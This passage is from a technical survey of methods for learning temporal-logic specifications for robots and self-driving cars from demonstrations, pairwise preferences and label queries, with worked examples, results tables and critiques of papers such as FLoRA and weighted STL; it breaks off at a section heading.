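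In 2017, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz learned short LTL formulas that separate demonstrations from random runs, which they generated from a model of the robot's environment. The random runs replace the bad traces, so a wrong model leads to wrong formulas. If the robot's motors make left turns more likely than the model assumes, "always turn left" will look like a goal. Roy and colleagues avoid such models because they want to treat the system as a black box.

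### Scoring driving plans without bad driving

Driving data have the same gap, because recordings consist almost entirely of acceptable driving. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns rules for choosing among the plans that a self-driving car's software proposes. The rules score plans and so rank them, but the training data contain no rankings, comparisons or bad examples, only human driving from the NuPlan dataset, which Xiong and colleagues treat as correct.

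FLoRA starts from 83 hand-designed predicates, of which 63 describe conditions, such as approaching a stop sign, and 20 describe the car's actions, such as stopping. Each predicate returns a value between −1 and 1, and a network similar to those in the previous section combines these values. The network's adjustable weights determine whether each predicate gets G, F or no temporal operator, whether it is negated, and whether the results are joined with ∧ or ∨. After training, the method keeps the operator with the largest weight in each place and simplifies the result into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this action".

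Training maximises the average score of the human drives, which on its own would lead to formulas that are always true. Two adjustments after each training step counteract this. One tightens every threshold by a small amount α, for example by increasing the distance that counts as safe. The other adds a small amount β to the weight of ∧ wherever the network joins clauses, since ∧ accepts fewer plans than ∨. In a test on car-following scenes, none of the learned rules were trivial with α = 10⁻⁵ and β = 10⁻³, but all of them were when either adjustment was switched off.

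The learned limits for comfortable acceleration were 3% to 11% below the values from a published user study, within one standard deviation in all four directions. In simulation, the software proposed 15 plans at a time and the car followed the one with the highest score. When other vehicles reacted to the car, FLoRA's overall driving score was 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.91 for expert-written rules and 0.81 for a neural network. When the other vehicles replayed recorded movements, the scores were 0.92, 0.90 and 0.79. FLoRA's lead over the expert rules was small, and in the replay setting it scored higher in five of nine types of scene, tied in two and scored lower in two.

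FLoRA's rules don't include the until operator U. Xiong and colleagues argue that φ U ψ can be written as F ψ ∧ G (φ ∨ ψ), but this formula is stronger because it requires φ or ψ to hold even after ψ has first occurred. For example, the trace {d} ; ∅ satisfies p U d but not F d ∧ G (p ∨ d).

They also argue that their two adjustments remove only spurious rules, because the data keep reinforcing the genuine ones. This holds only for behaviour that appears often enough in the data. For example, FLoRA usually finds a rule that allows a car to exceed the speed limit if it is overtaking. In scenes where overtaking is rare, such as following another car, the rule sometimes becomes a plain speed limit with no exception.

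## Fitting the weights of a fixed formula to human comparisons

FLoRA learned to rank driving plans from unranked recordings. Pairwise comparisons are more direct evidence of what people prefer. The methods in this section start with a formula written by an expert and use comparisons only to set the weight of each part.

### Weighted robustness

*Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) introduced weighted STL, which assigns a positive weight to each clause of every ∧ and ∨ and to each time step in the interval of every F and G. The weights change a signal's robustness value but not whether the signal satisfies the formula.

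There are several ways to put the weights into the calculation. Karagulle and colleagues use the simplest, which multiplies each value by its weight before taking the minimum or maximum:

- For φ ∧ ψ, take the smaller of w₁ times the value of φ and w₂ times the value of ψ. For φ ∨ ψ, take the larger.
- For G[a,b] φ, multiply the value of φ at each time step by that step's weight, and take the smallest product. For F[a,b] φ, take the largest.

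Suppose a robot must reach a goal region and keep clear of obstacles. Behaviour A has a goal margin of 2 and a clearance margin of 1, and behaviour B has 1.5 for both. In the table, the weight on the goal stays at 1 and the weight on clearance varies.

| Weight on clearance | Score of A (2, 1) | Score of B (1.5, 1.5) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain robustness) | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
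| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | A |

The larger weight on clearance makes clearance matter less, because doubling a positive margin makes it less likely to be the smallest. The goal margin then decides the comparison, and A has the better goal margin. For behaviours that violate both clauses the effect is the opposite, because a larger weight makes a negative margin more negative and so more likely to be the smallest. For this reason, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues warn in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* that the size of a weight is hard to interpret, although the ranking it produces is not.

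Mehdipour and colleagues propose a rule for the standard robustness measure that avoids the reversal. They scale the weights of a conjunction to sum to 1, then multiply each positive margin by 1 − w and each negative one by w, so the clause with the larger weight matters more whether the robot satisfies or violates it. With weights of 2/3 on the goal and 1/3 on clearance, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.5.

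Weights on time steps can express a preference for doing something early. In the earlier example, both robots had a robustness of 0.3 for F[0,10] (x < 0.5), although the first arrived earlier. With a weight of 2 on the reading at 8 seconds and 1 on the others, the first robot scores 0.4 and the second still scores 0.3.

Weights can also rank behaviours that all break a rule. In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues, a car can reach its goal on a partly blocked road only by driving through the blocked area or leaving its lane. If avoiding the blocked area has a larger weight than staying in lane, the route that leaves the lane gets the higher score.

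### Learning the weights from pairs

In all of these examples, somebody chose the weights by hand. Most users could not do that, since a single F over 20 time steps already has 20 weights. Karagulle and colleagues therefore learn the weights from pairs of signals in which a person has said which is better. Given a formula, they look for positive weights that give the better signal of every pair the higher weighted robustness.

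In the robot example, A scores higher than B when the clearance weight is more than 1.5 times the goal weight. Suppose the person also prefers A to a behaviour C, which has a goal margin of 3 and a clearance margin of 0.8. C overtakes A when the ratio of clearance weight to goal weight passes 2.5, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. Both answers are consistent with every ratio between 1.5 and 2.5.

Multiplying all the weights of the outermost operator by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number, so the ranking doesn't change. A common factor in the weights of an inner operator can be moved to the operator above it without changing any score. Karagulle and colleagues use these two facts to prove that if any positive weights fit the answers, some positive weights no larger than 1 do too, so the learner has to search only a bounded region.

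People sometimes contradict themselves, and then no weights may fit all the answers. The learner instead looks for the weights that order the largest number of pairs correctly. This number changes in jumps as the weights vary, so it gives a gradient method nothing to follow. Karagulle and colleagues tried two approximations:

- *Random sampling* draws 1,000 sets of weights and keeps the one that orders the most pairs correctly. It considers only weights that separate the two signals of each pair by at least 5% of the range of scores.
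- *Gradient descent* replaces the minimum, the maximum and the count of correct pairs with smooth functions, and starts from several random points.

Neither is guaranteed to find the best weights.

### What no choice of weights can do

Since weights never change the sign of the robustness, a signal that violates the formula cannot score higher than one that satisfies it. If the formula requires a full stop at a stop sign but a passenger prefers a rolling stop, where the car slows down without quite stopping, no weights can reproduce that preference. The learner accepts the error on that pair and fits the weights to the others.

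No choice of weights can rank a signal that violates the formula above one that satisfies it. This safety guarantee motivates the method, and it holds even if the person never sees a rule-breaking behaviour, or sees one and likes it. With three satisfying signals and two violating ones, the weights can reach at most 3! × 2! = 12 of the 120 possible rankings. The guarantee also means that the person's answers can't correct a badly written formula. If the formula requires a distance of 2 metres from pedestrians, a jerky drive that passes at 2.01 metres ranks above a smooth one that passes at 1.99 metres, however often people choose the smooth one.

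Some preferences don't match any choice of positive weights, even when both signals satisfy the formula. Suppose behaviour D has margins of 1.8 and 0.9, compared with A's 2 and 1. For any positive weights, D's weighted margins are both smaller than A's, so their minimum is smaller too. In longer formulas as well, a signal whose margin is smaller than another's at every inequality and time step always scores lower, because lowering every input to a minimum or maximum lowers the result.

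But people do not always prefer large margins. A passenger in a hurry may prefer the car to pass a pedestrian at 3 metres instead of 6. Weights can reproduce this choice only if the formula also includes a requirement on which the closer pass does better. For their second driving experiment, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues therefore wrote formulas with clauses that any reasonable drive satisfies, because each clause gives the learner more weights to adjust. One formula, for example, limits acceleration to 10 and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to 30.

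#### Trade-offs that the weights cannot express

Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, asked which rankings a weighted formula can produce at all. One of their examples has two clauses joined by ∧ and four signals with these margins:

- signal 1: 8 and 1/8
- signal 2: 2 and 1/2
- signal 3: 1/2 and 2
- signal 4: 1/8 and 8

There are 24 ways to rank four signals without ties. The paper lists seven that the formula can produce, but working through the ratio of the two weights gives only six. The list includes the ranking 3, 2, 1, 4, which is impossible because the second weight would have to be smaller than the first for signal 3 to beat signal 2, and larger than the first for signal 1 to beat signal 4. None of the six possible rankings puts both signals 1 and 4 above signals 2 and 3, so the formula can't represent a person who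 prefers either extreme to a compromise.

If φ is the original formula, φ ∨ φ has the same meaning, but with separate weights on its two copies it can produce all 24 rankings of the four signals. The ∨ takes the larger of two weighted minimums, so a different weight can set each signal's score. The number of weights is a poor guide to which rankings a formula can produce, since φ ∧ φ has as many weights as φ ∨ φ but produces no more rankings than φ. A minimum of two minimums is still one minimum over the same two margins.

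Karagulle and colleagues also give a mixed-integer program that can certify that a formula is able to produce every ranking of a given set of signals. On a robot navigation task, they report that a realistic formula can fail to produce every ranking when the trajectories are similar, though it can produce every ranking of some larger sets.

#### Rules that contain an equality

A full stop requires the speed to be exactly 0. In STL this is the conjunction of v ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0, whose margins are v and −v. The smaller margin is 0 when the car has stopped and negative otherwise. Every car that obeys the rule therefore scores 0 on it whatever its weight, so all the good drives can tie at 0.

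Karagulle and colleagues say that such rules are common in driving. Their solution is to replace the equality with a true-or-false signal that has a value of +∞ when the equality holds and −∞ when it doesn't. If the car stops, the rule drops out of the minimum, and the other clauses decide the score. (Their stop-sign formula also requires that the speed is never negative. Any car that stops has a margin of 0 on that clause too, so it presumably needs similar treatment.)

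This solution leaves the rule with no tolerance. In the later experiment, adding a little random noise to one participant's fourth-ranked drive made it violate the formula and moved it to last place. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues present this as evidence that the method responds to safety violations. But the formula required a full stop, and if the noise affected the speed, even the smallest error would break that rule. A speed sensor in a real car always has some noise, so in practice someone would have to decide how slow counts as stopped.

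### The driving study

Karagulle and colleagues tested their learner with eight participants aged 25 to 35 in two simulated scenarios. In one, a car approaches a stop sign. In the other, it approaches a crosswalk and must stay below a speed limit and wait behind the crosswalk until a pedestrian has crossed. For each scenario, they simulated 100 drives that obey the rules and showed each participant 50 pairs, leaving out pairs that were too similar to tell apart.

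They then compared their method with two standard ones, using ten random splits of each participant's answers into 35 training pairs and 15 test pairs. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each drive a score and assumes that a participant is more likely to choose a drive the further its score exceeds the other's. A *support vector machine* learns a boundary between "first is better" and "second is better". Both used five frequency bands of the signals and the plain robustness value as features. The table shows the average percentage of pairs that each method predicted correctly.

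| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Pedestrian, training | Pedestrian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random sampling | 81.2 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Weighted STL, gradient descent | 80.2 | 72.4 | too slow | too slow |
| Bradley–Terry | 82.7 | 75.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Support vector machine | 78.9 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

At the stop sign, random sampling and the two baselines have nearly the same accuracy. In the pedestrian scenario, weighted STL leads by 2.7 points, which is less than half a pair in a 15-pair test. With eight participants, this lead is too small to show that weighted STL predicts people better. The results do show that restricting the score to weighted versions of a traffic rule reduced accuracy little or not at all on these drives.

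#### The safety test

The methods differed most clearly in a test that used one participant's answers for the stop-sign scenario. Karagulle and colleagues simulated 100 drives that break the rule, paired each with one that obeys it, and checked how often each method preferred the rule-following drive. The participant did not judge these pairs, because the rule determines the right answer.

| Training data | Weighted STL | Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
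|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's 50 pairs of lawful drives | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| The same, plus 50 pairs with one unlawful drive | 100% | 87% | 100% |

Weighted STL's 100% accuracy follows from the sign argument and would be the same for any weights. The baselines did worse than chance when trained only on lawful drives, because although plain robustness was one of their features, the training data contained no violations to learn from. After training on examples with violations, they did much better on the 50 unlawful drives held back for testing, and the support vector machine made no mistakes. Karagulle and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee correct results on other pairs, and that realistic examples of dangerous driving are hard to obtain.

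However, the baselines could easily get the same guarantee. A program could check each drive against the unweighted formula, rank every violating drive below every satisfying one, and use the support vector machine only to rank drives within each group. This would also score 100%. The stronger argument for weighted STL is that it gives one formula that planning software can use directly to generate a drive, while a support vector machine on frequency bands is of very little use to the planner.

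#### How consistent people are

In the stop-sign scenario, participants answered the same 50 questions twice. Karagulle and colleagues report results for four participants, and all methods predicted the test answers less accurately for those who were less consistent.

Some of the remaining error is therefore unavoidable. Suppose a person who is asked the same questions twice gives the same answer both times to 80% of them, and each answer independently has the same chance of differing from a fixed underlying preference. Then about 89% of the answers match that preference, because 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80, and even a model that matched the preference perfectly would predict only 89% of the answers. In this case, an accuracy of 77% would be about 12 percentage points below the limit.

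### An exact search for the weights

Random sampling may miss the best weights, particularly when there are many of them. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, for which solvers can prove that a solution is optimal. The weights of nested operators multiply each other, which a linear program does not allow, so the method takes logarithms to turn the products into sums. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so it first removes the parts of the calculation with the wrong sign.

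One of their examples is the formula F[3,5] (0 ≤ x ≤ 5) and the readings 5, 6, 7, −1, 4 and 2 at times 0 to 5. The interval covers the last three readings. The margins for x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 5 are:

- at time 3: −1 and 6, with a minimum of −1
- at time 4: 4 and 1, with a minimum of 1
- at time 5: 2 and 3, with a minimum of 2

F takes the maximum, which is 2. Positive weights can't make the negative value at time 3 exceed a positive one, so the method prunes time 3. For a signal that satisfies the formula, it prunes every branch whose value is zero or negative. For a signal that violates the formula, it keeps only the negative branches, takes logarithms of their absolute values, and swaps minimum and maximum.

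After pruning, every remaining number is positive. Let w₄ and w₅ be the weights on the two time steps and u₁ and u₂ the weights on the two inequalities. The logarithm of the weighted robustness is the larger of:

- ln w₄ + min(ln u₁ + ln 4, ln u₂ + ln 1)
- ln w₅ + min(ln u₁ + ln 2, ln u₂ + ln 3)

The unknowns are the logarithms of the weights, which appear only in sums. Yes-or-no variables record which argument each minimum or maximum picks and which pairs are ordered correctly, and the program maximises the number of correct pairs. The logarithm is increasing, so it preserves the order of the scores, and Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay prove that neither step changes which weights are best.

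The guarantee holds only if the solver finishes. On a larger problem, ranking Formula 1 drivers (discussed in a later section), the solver was stopped after four hours without proving its answer optimal. The guarantee also covers only the pairs in the training data, so the best weights for those pairs may still predict new answers badly.

#### One flipped preference

They demonstrated the method on a simulated robot that starts in one corner of a square room. It must visit region A or region B in the first ten seconds, reach region C in the next ten, avoid an unsafe region in the middle and stay inside the room. The map is the one on which Mehdipour and colleagues had shown that hand-chosen weights can steer a robot to either A or B. The 2025 experiment had these steps:

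1. Draw ten random sets of weights, and plan the robot's best trajectory for each.
2. Group the ten trajectories into five pairs and choose a preferred one in each.
3. Make two more datasets, one with a single answer flipped and one with all five flipped.
4. Learn weights from each dataset, and plan the trajectory with the highest weighted robustness under those weights.

The three datasets led to three clearly different trajectories. Karagulle and colleagues conclude that the method responds to even small changes in preferences.

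That sensitivity is not clearly an advantage. The formula's outer F and G operators alone have 64 time-step weights, so many different sets of weights fit the five comparisons equally well, and the robot's route depends partly on which set the solver returns. If the flipped answer was a mistake, the robot would still change its behaviour to match it. The experiment has no held-out comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the person would have wanted the new route.

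### Asking fewer questions

Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 pairs could overwhelm participants. In their second 2024 paper, the learner therefore chooses each question based on the answers so far. It first draws a finite set of candidate weights at random and assigns them equal probabilities. It updates these probabilities after each answer.

The update needs a model of how people choose. The learner uses the Bradley–Terry model with weighted robustness as the score, so that the probability of choosing signal i over signal j is

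1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

With a clearance weight of 2, A scores 2 and B scores 1.5, which gives a 62% chance that the person chooses A. With a clearance weight of 1, the chance is 38%. If the person chooses A, the learner multiplies the probability of each candidate weight by the chance of that choice under that weight, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

The learner picks the question with the largest expected *information gain*, the one whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the candidate clearance weights are 1, 1.7, 2.2 and 3, and the behaviours are A, B and C from before.

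| Clearance weight | A or B? | A or C? | B or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | B |
| 1.7 | A | A | B |
| 2.2 | A | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | C |

If people never made mistakes, "B or C?" would be the best first question, since either answer rules out two candidates, while the other questions may rule out only one. If the answer is C, asking "A or C?" next leaves only one candidate.

In the choice model, people make mistakes at a rate that depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying all weights by 10 changes no ranking, but it makes the modelled person's answers much more consistent. In this example, it raises the expected information gain from asking "B or C?" from about 0.06 bits to 0.72 bits, out of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four candidates. The user therefore has to choose the scale, which represents how much the learner trusts each answer. Karagulle and colleagues set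 it through a number u, the largest probability that the model may give to the less likely answer to any question.

#### What the guarantee is worth

The learner returns the most probable weights, which are not always the weights that match the most answers. Karagulle and colleagues prove a limit on the difference. On the questions asked so far, the two sets of weights agree on at least a fraction

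1 − log(1 − u) / log(u)

This is 95% for u = 0.1 and 56% for u = 0.36, the value in their study with people. With 12 questions, the two could therefore disagree on five.

The bound is weakest at the values of u that worked best in tests with simulated people. Values between 0.32 and 0.46 recovered the correct weights with fewer than 12 questions. Small values gave perfect agreement on the questions asked but poor agreement on the rest, because a single mismatch eliminated a candidate and many of the remaining candidates were wrong on other questions. When answers are noisy, asking the most informative question at each step is not guaranteed to give the best sequence of questions unless the learner may repeat questions.

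#### Results

In simulations with error-free answers and the true weights among the candidates, the learner needed a median of 10 questions in both driving scenarios, compared with 25.5 and 24 when questions were chosen at random. Real people's weights will rarely be among the randomly sampled candidates. In a separate test that left out the true weights, the returned weights agreed with the simulated person on 88% of all possible questions in one scenario and 83% in the other.

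In the study with people, 11 participants sat in a driving simulator and compared recorded drives in two scenarios, a pedestrian crossing and overtaking on a highway. Professional racing drivers had produced 17 drives for each scenario, given only cues such as "aggressive" or "cautious". Each participant answered up to 12 questions per scenario, and the learner stopped earlier if one candidate reached a probability of 99%. Participants then answered three validation questions, comparing the drive with the highest learned score to the lowest-scoring drive, the median one and a random one.

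The learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used for learning and 79% of the validation answers. Validation agreement rose to 86% when only the cases that reached the 99% confidence threshold were included. Four of the 21 completed cases did not reach it, and in three of those the weights matched at most one of the three validation answers. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning that the learned weights may not match further answers.

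The validation was fairly easy, though. It used only 63 answers, and one question in three compared the drive the learner ranked first with the one it ranked last. The study also didn't test any other method, so it doesn't show whether the formula helped or whether any score learned from 12 well-chosen questions would have done as well.

Some of the learned rankings go well beyond the evidence. The learner never asked six of the participants to compare two very similar pedestrian drives, yet the weights for one of them ranked these drives second and eleventh out of 17. Karagulle and colleagues take this as a sign that temporal logic captures features that simple distance misses. It could equally mean that 12 questions are too few to determine many of the weights.

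### Weighted robustness as a reward

So far, the learned score has ranked finished trajectories or served as a planner's objective, but it could also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a reward from the robustness of hand-written specifications, in a language that arranges temporal conditions in a tree of subtasks. The reward at each step is the change in the robustness of the trajectory so far. These changes add up to the final robustness minus the initial robustness, so a policy that maximises the undiscounted total also maximises the final robustness.

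This reward can be zero even when the robot's behaviour improves. Suppose a robot must always keep its distance from obstacles, and its clearance margins over four steps are 1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The robustness at each step is the smallest margin so far, which gives 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The reward is −0.6 at the second step and zero after that, even though the robot moves away from the obstacle, because the minimum can't rise again. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* adds reward terms for such situations, including one that keeps the reward informative after a safety violation.

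Learned weights would not remove this problem, because a weighted minimum can't rise again either. They would also weaken the safety guarantee, which compares individual trajectories, while reinforcement learning maximises an average. If one policy always scores 1, and another scores 3 in nine runs out of ten and −1 in the tenth because it breaks the rules, the learner would choose the second for its higher average of 2.6. It would do so even though every lawful run still outranks every unlawful one. A designer would have to add a penalty for violations or a limit on how often they may happen, and people's comparisons of lawful drives don't show how large either should be.

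## Choosing between whole formulas by questioning people

The weight learners in the previous section need a formula that an expert has already written. Without one, a learner has to use people's answers to choose between whole formulas, which may differ in their events, operators and size. These answers can be comparisons or labels. The number needed depends on how much each kind of answer reveals about the formula and on which traces the learner shows people.

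### Scoring formulas by people's choices

One approach treats every candidate formula as a prediction of how the person will choose. As an illustration, take the Bradley–Terry model again, but score a trace 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. If traces A and B have scores a and b, the person chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − b)))

where β is the strength of the preference. With β = 2, the person chooses a satisfying trace over a violating one 88% of the time, and picks at random between two traces with the same score. Before any answers, each formula has a weight of e^(−0.5 × size), which favours short formulas. (A later section asks what such a penalty does to the result.)

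Suppose the candidates are F d, "deliver at some point", and F (p ∧ F d), "pick up, then deliver". Their sizes are 2 and 5, so the shorter one starts out 4.5 times as likely. The learner shows {p} ; {d} and {d} ; {p}, and the person chooses the first. Both traces satisfy F d, so that formula gives this choice a probability of 0.5. Only the first satisfies the longer formula, which gives the choice a probability of 0.88. Each such choice multiplies the odds in favour of the longer formula by 0.88 / 0.5, about 1.76.

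| Choices of pickup-then-deliver | Odds of the longer formula against the shorter | Probability of the longer formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 41% |
| 3 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 5 | 3.79 | 79% |

Three choices are enough to outweigh the penalty. Even a more reliable person would have to make at least three, because F d gives the choice a probability of 0.5 whatever β is, so the factor can never exceed 2.

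A label is stronger evidence here than a comparison. Suppose the person labels {d} ; {p} as bad, and labels are wrong 12% of the time. The odds then change by a factor of 0.88 / 0.12, about 7.3, so one label outweighs the penalty. Labels would have to be wrong 36% of the time to be as weak as the comparisons.

A comparison of two traces is as strong as a label only when the two formulas rank the traces in opposite orders. F p and F d do this for the traces {p} and {d}, because F p accepts only {p} and F d accepts only {d}. F d and F (p ∧ F d) never rank two traces in opposite orders, because every trace that satisfies F (p ∧ F d) also satisfies F d.

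#### Ties, and the scale of robustness

Now suppose the person compares a four-step delivery with a twelve-step delivery, and the robot picks up the parcel first in both. Both traces satisfy both formulas, so each formula gives either answer a probability of 0.5. No number of such answers changes the odds between the formulas, even if the person strongly prefers fast deliveries. To learn from these answers, the learner needs either a candidate formula that one of the traces violates, such as one with a deadline, or a score finer than true and false.

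For STL, robustness is such a score. But each formula measures it in its own units. Take two formulas from earlier sections as candidates, the arrival rule F[0,10] (x < 0.5) and the speed limit G (v ≤ 6). Trip A comes as close as 0.2 metres and peaks at 5 metres per second. Trip B comes as close as 0.4 metres and peaks at 4. With β = 1, the predictions are:

| Candidate | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Probability of choosing A |
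|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,10] (x < 0.5), in metres | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| F[0,10] (x < 50), the same rule in centimetres | 30 | 10 | almost 1 |
| G (v ≤ 6) | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |

If the person chooses B, the odds in favour of the speed-limit formula rise by a factor of 1.6 when the distance is in metres and by a factor of more than 300 million when it is in centimetres. With centimetres, a single answer practically rules out the distance formula, although neither the rule nor the person has changed.

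Weight learning has a milder form of this problem, in which the scale of the weights sets how reliable the learner assumes each answer is. When the learner compares formulas, the scale can also decide which one it chooses. Dividing each margin by the range of its signal helps, but someone has to choose the range. The learner could instead fit a separate β for each formula, which cancels the units, but it would then have to estimate one more number per candidate, and a handful of answers is too few to estimate it well.

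### Comparisons as constraints

The alternative is to do without scores. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that the person's preferences are *membership-respecting*, meaning that the person never prefers a bad trace to a good one. (This is Ameesh Shah, not Ankit Shah, whose Bayesian learner was mentioned earlier.) If the person prefers B to A, the learner discards every formula that A satisfies and B violates. The person may also answer "equally good", which rules out every formula that is true of only one of the two traces, or "I can't compare them", which rules out nothing.

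The table applies these rules to the pair from the illustration. The third candidate, ¬p U d, means that the robot delivers and does not pick up before delivering.

| Answer | F d | F (p ∧ F d) | ¬p U d |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p} ; {d} is better | stays | stays | ruled out |
| {d} ; {p} is better | stays | ruled out | stays |
| equally good | stays | ruled out | ruled out |
| can't compare | stays | stays | stays |

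Here no answer rules out F d, even if the person chooses pickup-then-deliver a thousand times. In the logistic model, a person whose rule is F d picks at random between two traces that both deliver. Under the weaker assumption of Shah and colleagues, that person can have a steady preference between them, perhaps for reasons outside the formula. This is more realistic, but it makes comparisons less informative. If one formula implies another, as here, then for every pair of traces some answer fits both formulas, and only a label is certain to separate them.

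The assumption also fails for the passenger from the previous section who prefers a rolling stop to a full one. For a weight learner, this answer was one more pair it could not fit, but here it eliminates the correct formula.

Shah and colleagues' method can detect some wrong answers. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or prefer a trace they have labelled bad to one they have labelled good. The first mistake creates a loop when the learner orders the traces. With the second, no formula fits all the answers, and the SAT solver can identify a small set that contradict each other. In both cases the learner drops the contradictory answers or asks the person to correct them. It cannot detect a wrong answer if some other formula fits all the answers.

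#### Labels or comparisons

Why use comparisons at all, if labels reveal more? Shah and colleagues cite evidence that people make fewer mistakes when they compare two behaviours than when they label one, and that they prefer doing it. Their learner therefore takes a cost for each kind of question and tries to keep the total low. At each turn it does the following:

1. Pick two candidates that fit all the answers so far, and up to four traces that tell them apart.
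2. Among these traces, find the label question and the comparison question that would leave the fewest candidates in the worst case.
3. Choose between the two questions with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose value is uncertain. One input to this choice is the worst case for each question, and the other is how well each kind of question has worked so far.

The second input matters because comparisons are of little use if the person answers "can't compare" most of the time. At the other extreme, if the person could rank every trace from best to worst, the learner would need labels only to find the cut-off. Ten labels would be enough for 1,000 ranked traces, since each label halves the range that could contain the cut-off.

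The learner scores each question by multiplying its relative cost by the fraction of candidates that would remain, and lower scores are better. If a label costs 4 and a comparison costs 1, their relative costs are 1 and 0.25. A label that removes half the candidates then scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while a comparison that removes none scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, which is better. So when labels cost much more than comparisons, the rule favours comparisons even if they remove few candidates. The bandit algorithm chooses questions at random, guided by these scores, so it still asks for some labels.

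The first experiment used a robot on coloured tiles. The learner was given the rules that the robot must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, and had to learn that after a water tile the robot must visit a dryer before recharging. The teacher was a program with a random preference order consistent with the correct labels, and it answered "can't compare" about one time in ten. As the effort assigned to a label rose, the learner replaced labels with comparisons, using about 2.03 extra comparisons for each label saved. Comparisons therefore reduce a person's effort only if a label takes more than about twice as much effort as a comparison. L\*, the classic algorithm for learning automata, needed 11 labels on the same task. When a label was assigned four times the effort of a comparison, the new learner needed fewer labels than L\* but asked more questions overall.

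The second experiment involved two unknown thresholds for a car, the longest acceptable journey and the smallest comfortable distance to other cars. Over 100 random targets, it took about 2.4 comparisons to save one label. At low label costs, allowing comparisons sometimes also increased the number of labels. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to the greedy choice of questions and partly to settings they had tuned for high label costs.

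Neither experiment used human participants or searched over LTL formulas. The method would extend easily to LTL, though, because it needs only the truth value of each candidate formula on each trace. In Neider and Gavran's SAT encoding, a comparison would add one constraint requiring the formula to be false on the worse trace or true on the better one.

### Learning an ordering of goals

A single formula divides traces into good and bad, but people often have more than two levels. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the example of a bee robot that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids on a limited battery. Its supervisor distinguishes four outcomes:

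- best: tulips first, then at least one other type of flower
- in between: two types of flower, starting with daisies or orchids
- also in between: only tulips
- worst: nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids

The supervisor does not rank the two middle outcomes against each other. The learner has to infer the four goals and their order from comparisons between finite traces. For each pair of traces, the supervisor says which one is better, or that they are equally good or incomparable.

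The result is a *preference automaton*, which gives each state a rank instead of making it accepting or rejecting. A partial order determines which ranks are better than others. All traces that end in states of the same rank are equally good, so each rank corresponds to one goal.

Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a preference automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons. They reduce from the problem of finding a small ordinary automaton that separates good traces from bad ones, which was already known to be NP-hard. They treat all the good traces as equal, all the bad traces as equal, and every good trace as better than every bad one. Any k-state preference automaton that fits these comparisons becomes a k-state ordinary automaton that separates the traces if its accepting states are exactly those with the same rank as the good traces. A fast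 method for preference automata would therefore solve the older problem too. The problem is in NP because a proposed automaton can be checked easily by running each trace through it.

So no fast algorithm finds the smallest automaton for every set of comparisons, unless every NP-complete problem has one. Rahmani and Fu give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds it when the comparisons are rich enough:

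1. Group the traces that the person has called equally good, directly or through a chain of such answers. Each group gets a rank.
2. Order the ranks by the strict preferences, again including chains.
3. Build a tree with one state for every beginning of a trace in the sample.
4. Go through the states in a fixed order and merge each with an earlier one where possible. Reject a merge if it would force two traces of different rank into the same state.

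For example, if the algorithm merged the state after a pickup with the starting state, the automaton would no longer record the pickup, and the traces {p} ; {d} and {d} would end in the same state. If the person prefers the first trace to the second, the traces have different ranks, so the algorithm does not merge the two states.

A sample is "rich enough" if it covers every transition of the true automaton, contains, for each state, a trace that reaches it, distinguishes every pair of states by a comparison between traces with the same ending, and determines the order of all its traces. Rahmani and Fu tested how often random samples led to the right automaton for the bee robot. They used ten samples per setting, and a program supplied the comparisons.

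| Traces in the sample | Correct when each trace is compared with a third of the others | Correct when each is compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

Comparing each of 200 traces with half of the others takes at least 10,000 comparisons. Karagulle and colleagues found that 50 could already overwhelm participants, so nobody could collect such a sample by hand. The algorithm also does not choose which comparisons it receives, and it assumes that they contain no mistakes.

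Like the alternating automata mentioned earlier, a preference automaton can express goals that no LTLf formula can. In the example that Rahmani and Fu use to explain their algorithm, the rank of a trace depends on whether each of two events occurs an even or odd number of times. A user who wants formulas would have to restrict the search or translate the learned goals afterwards, which is not always possible.

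### Asking about a trace on which two formulas disagree

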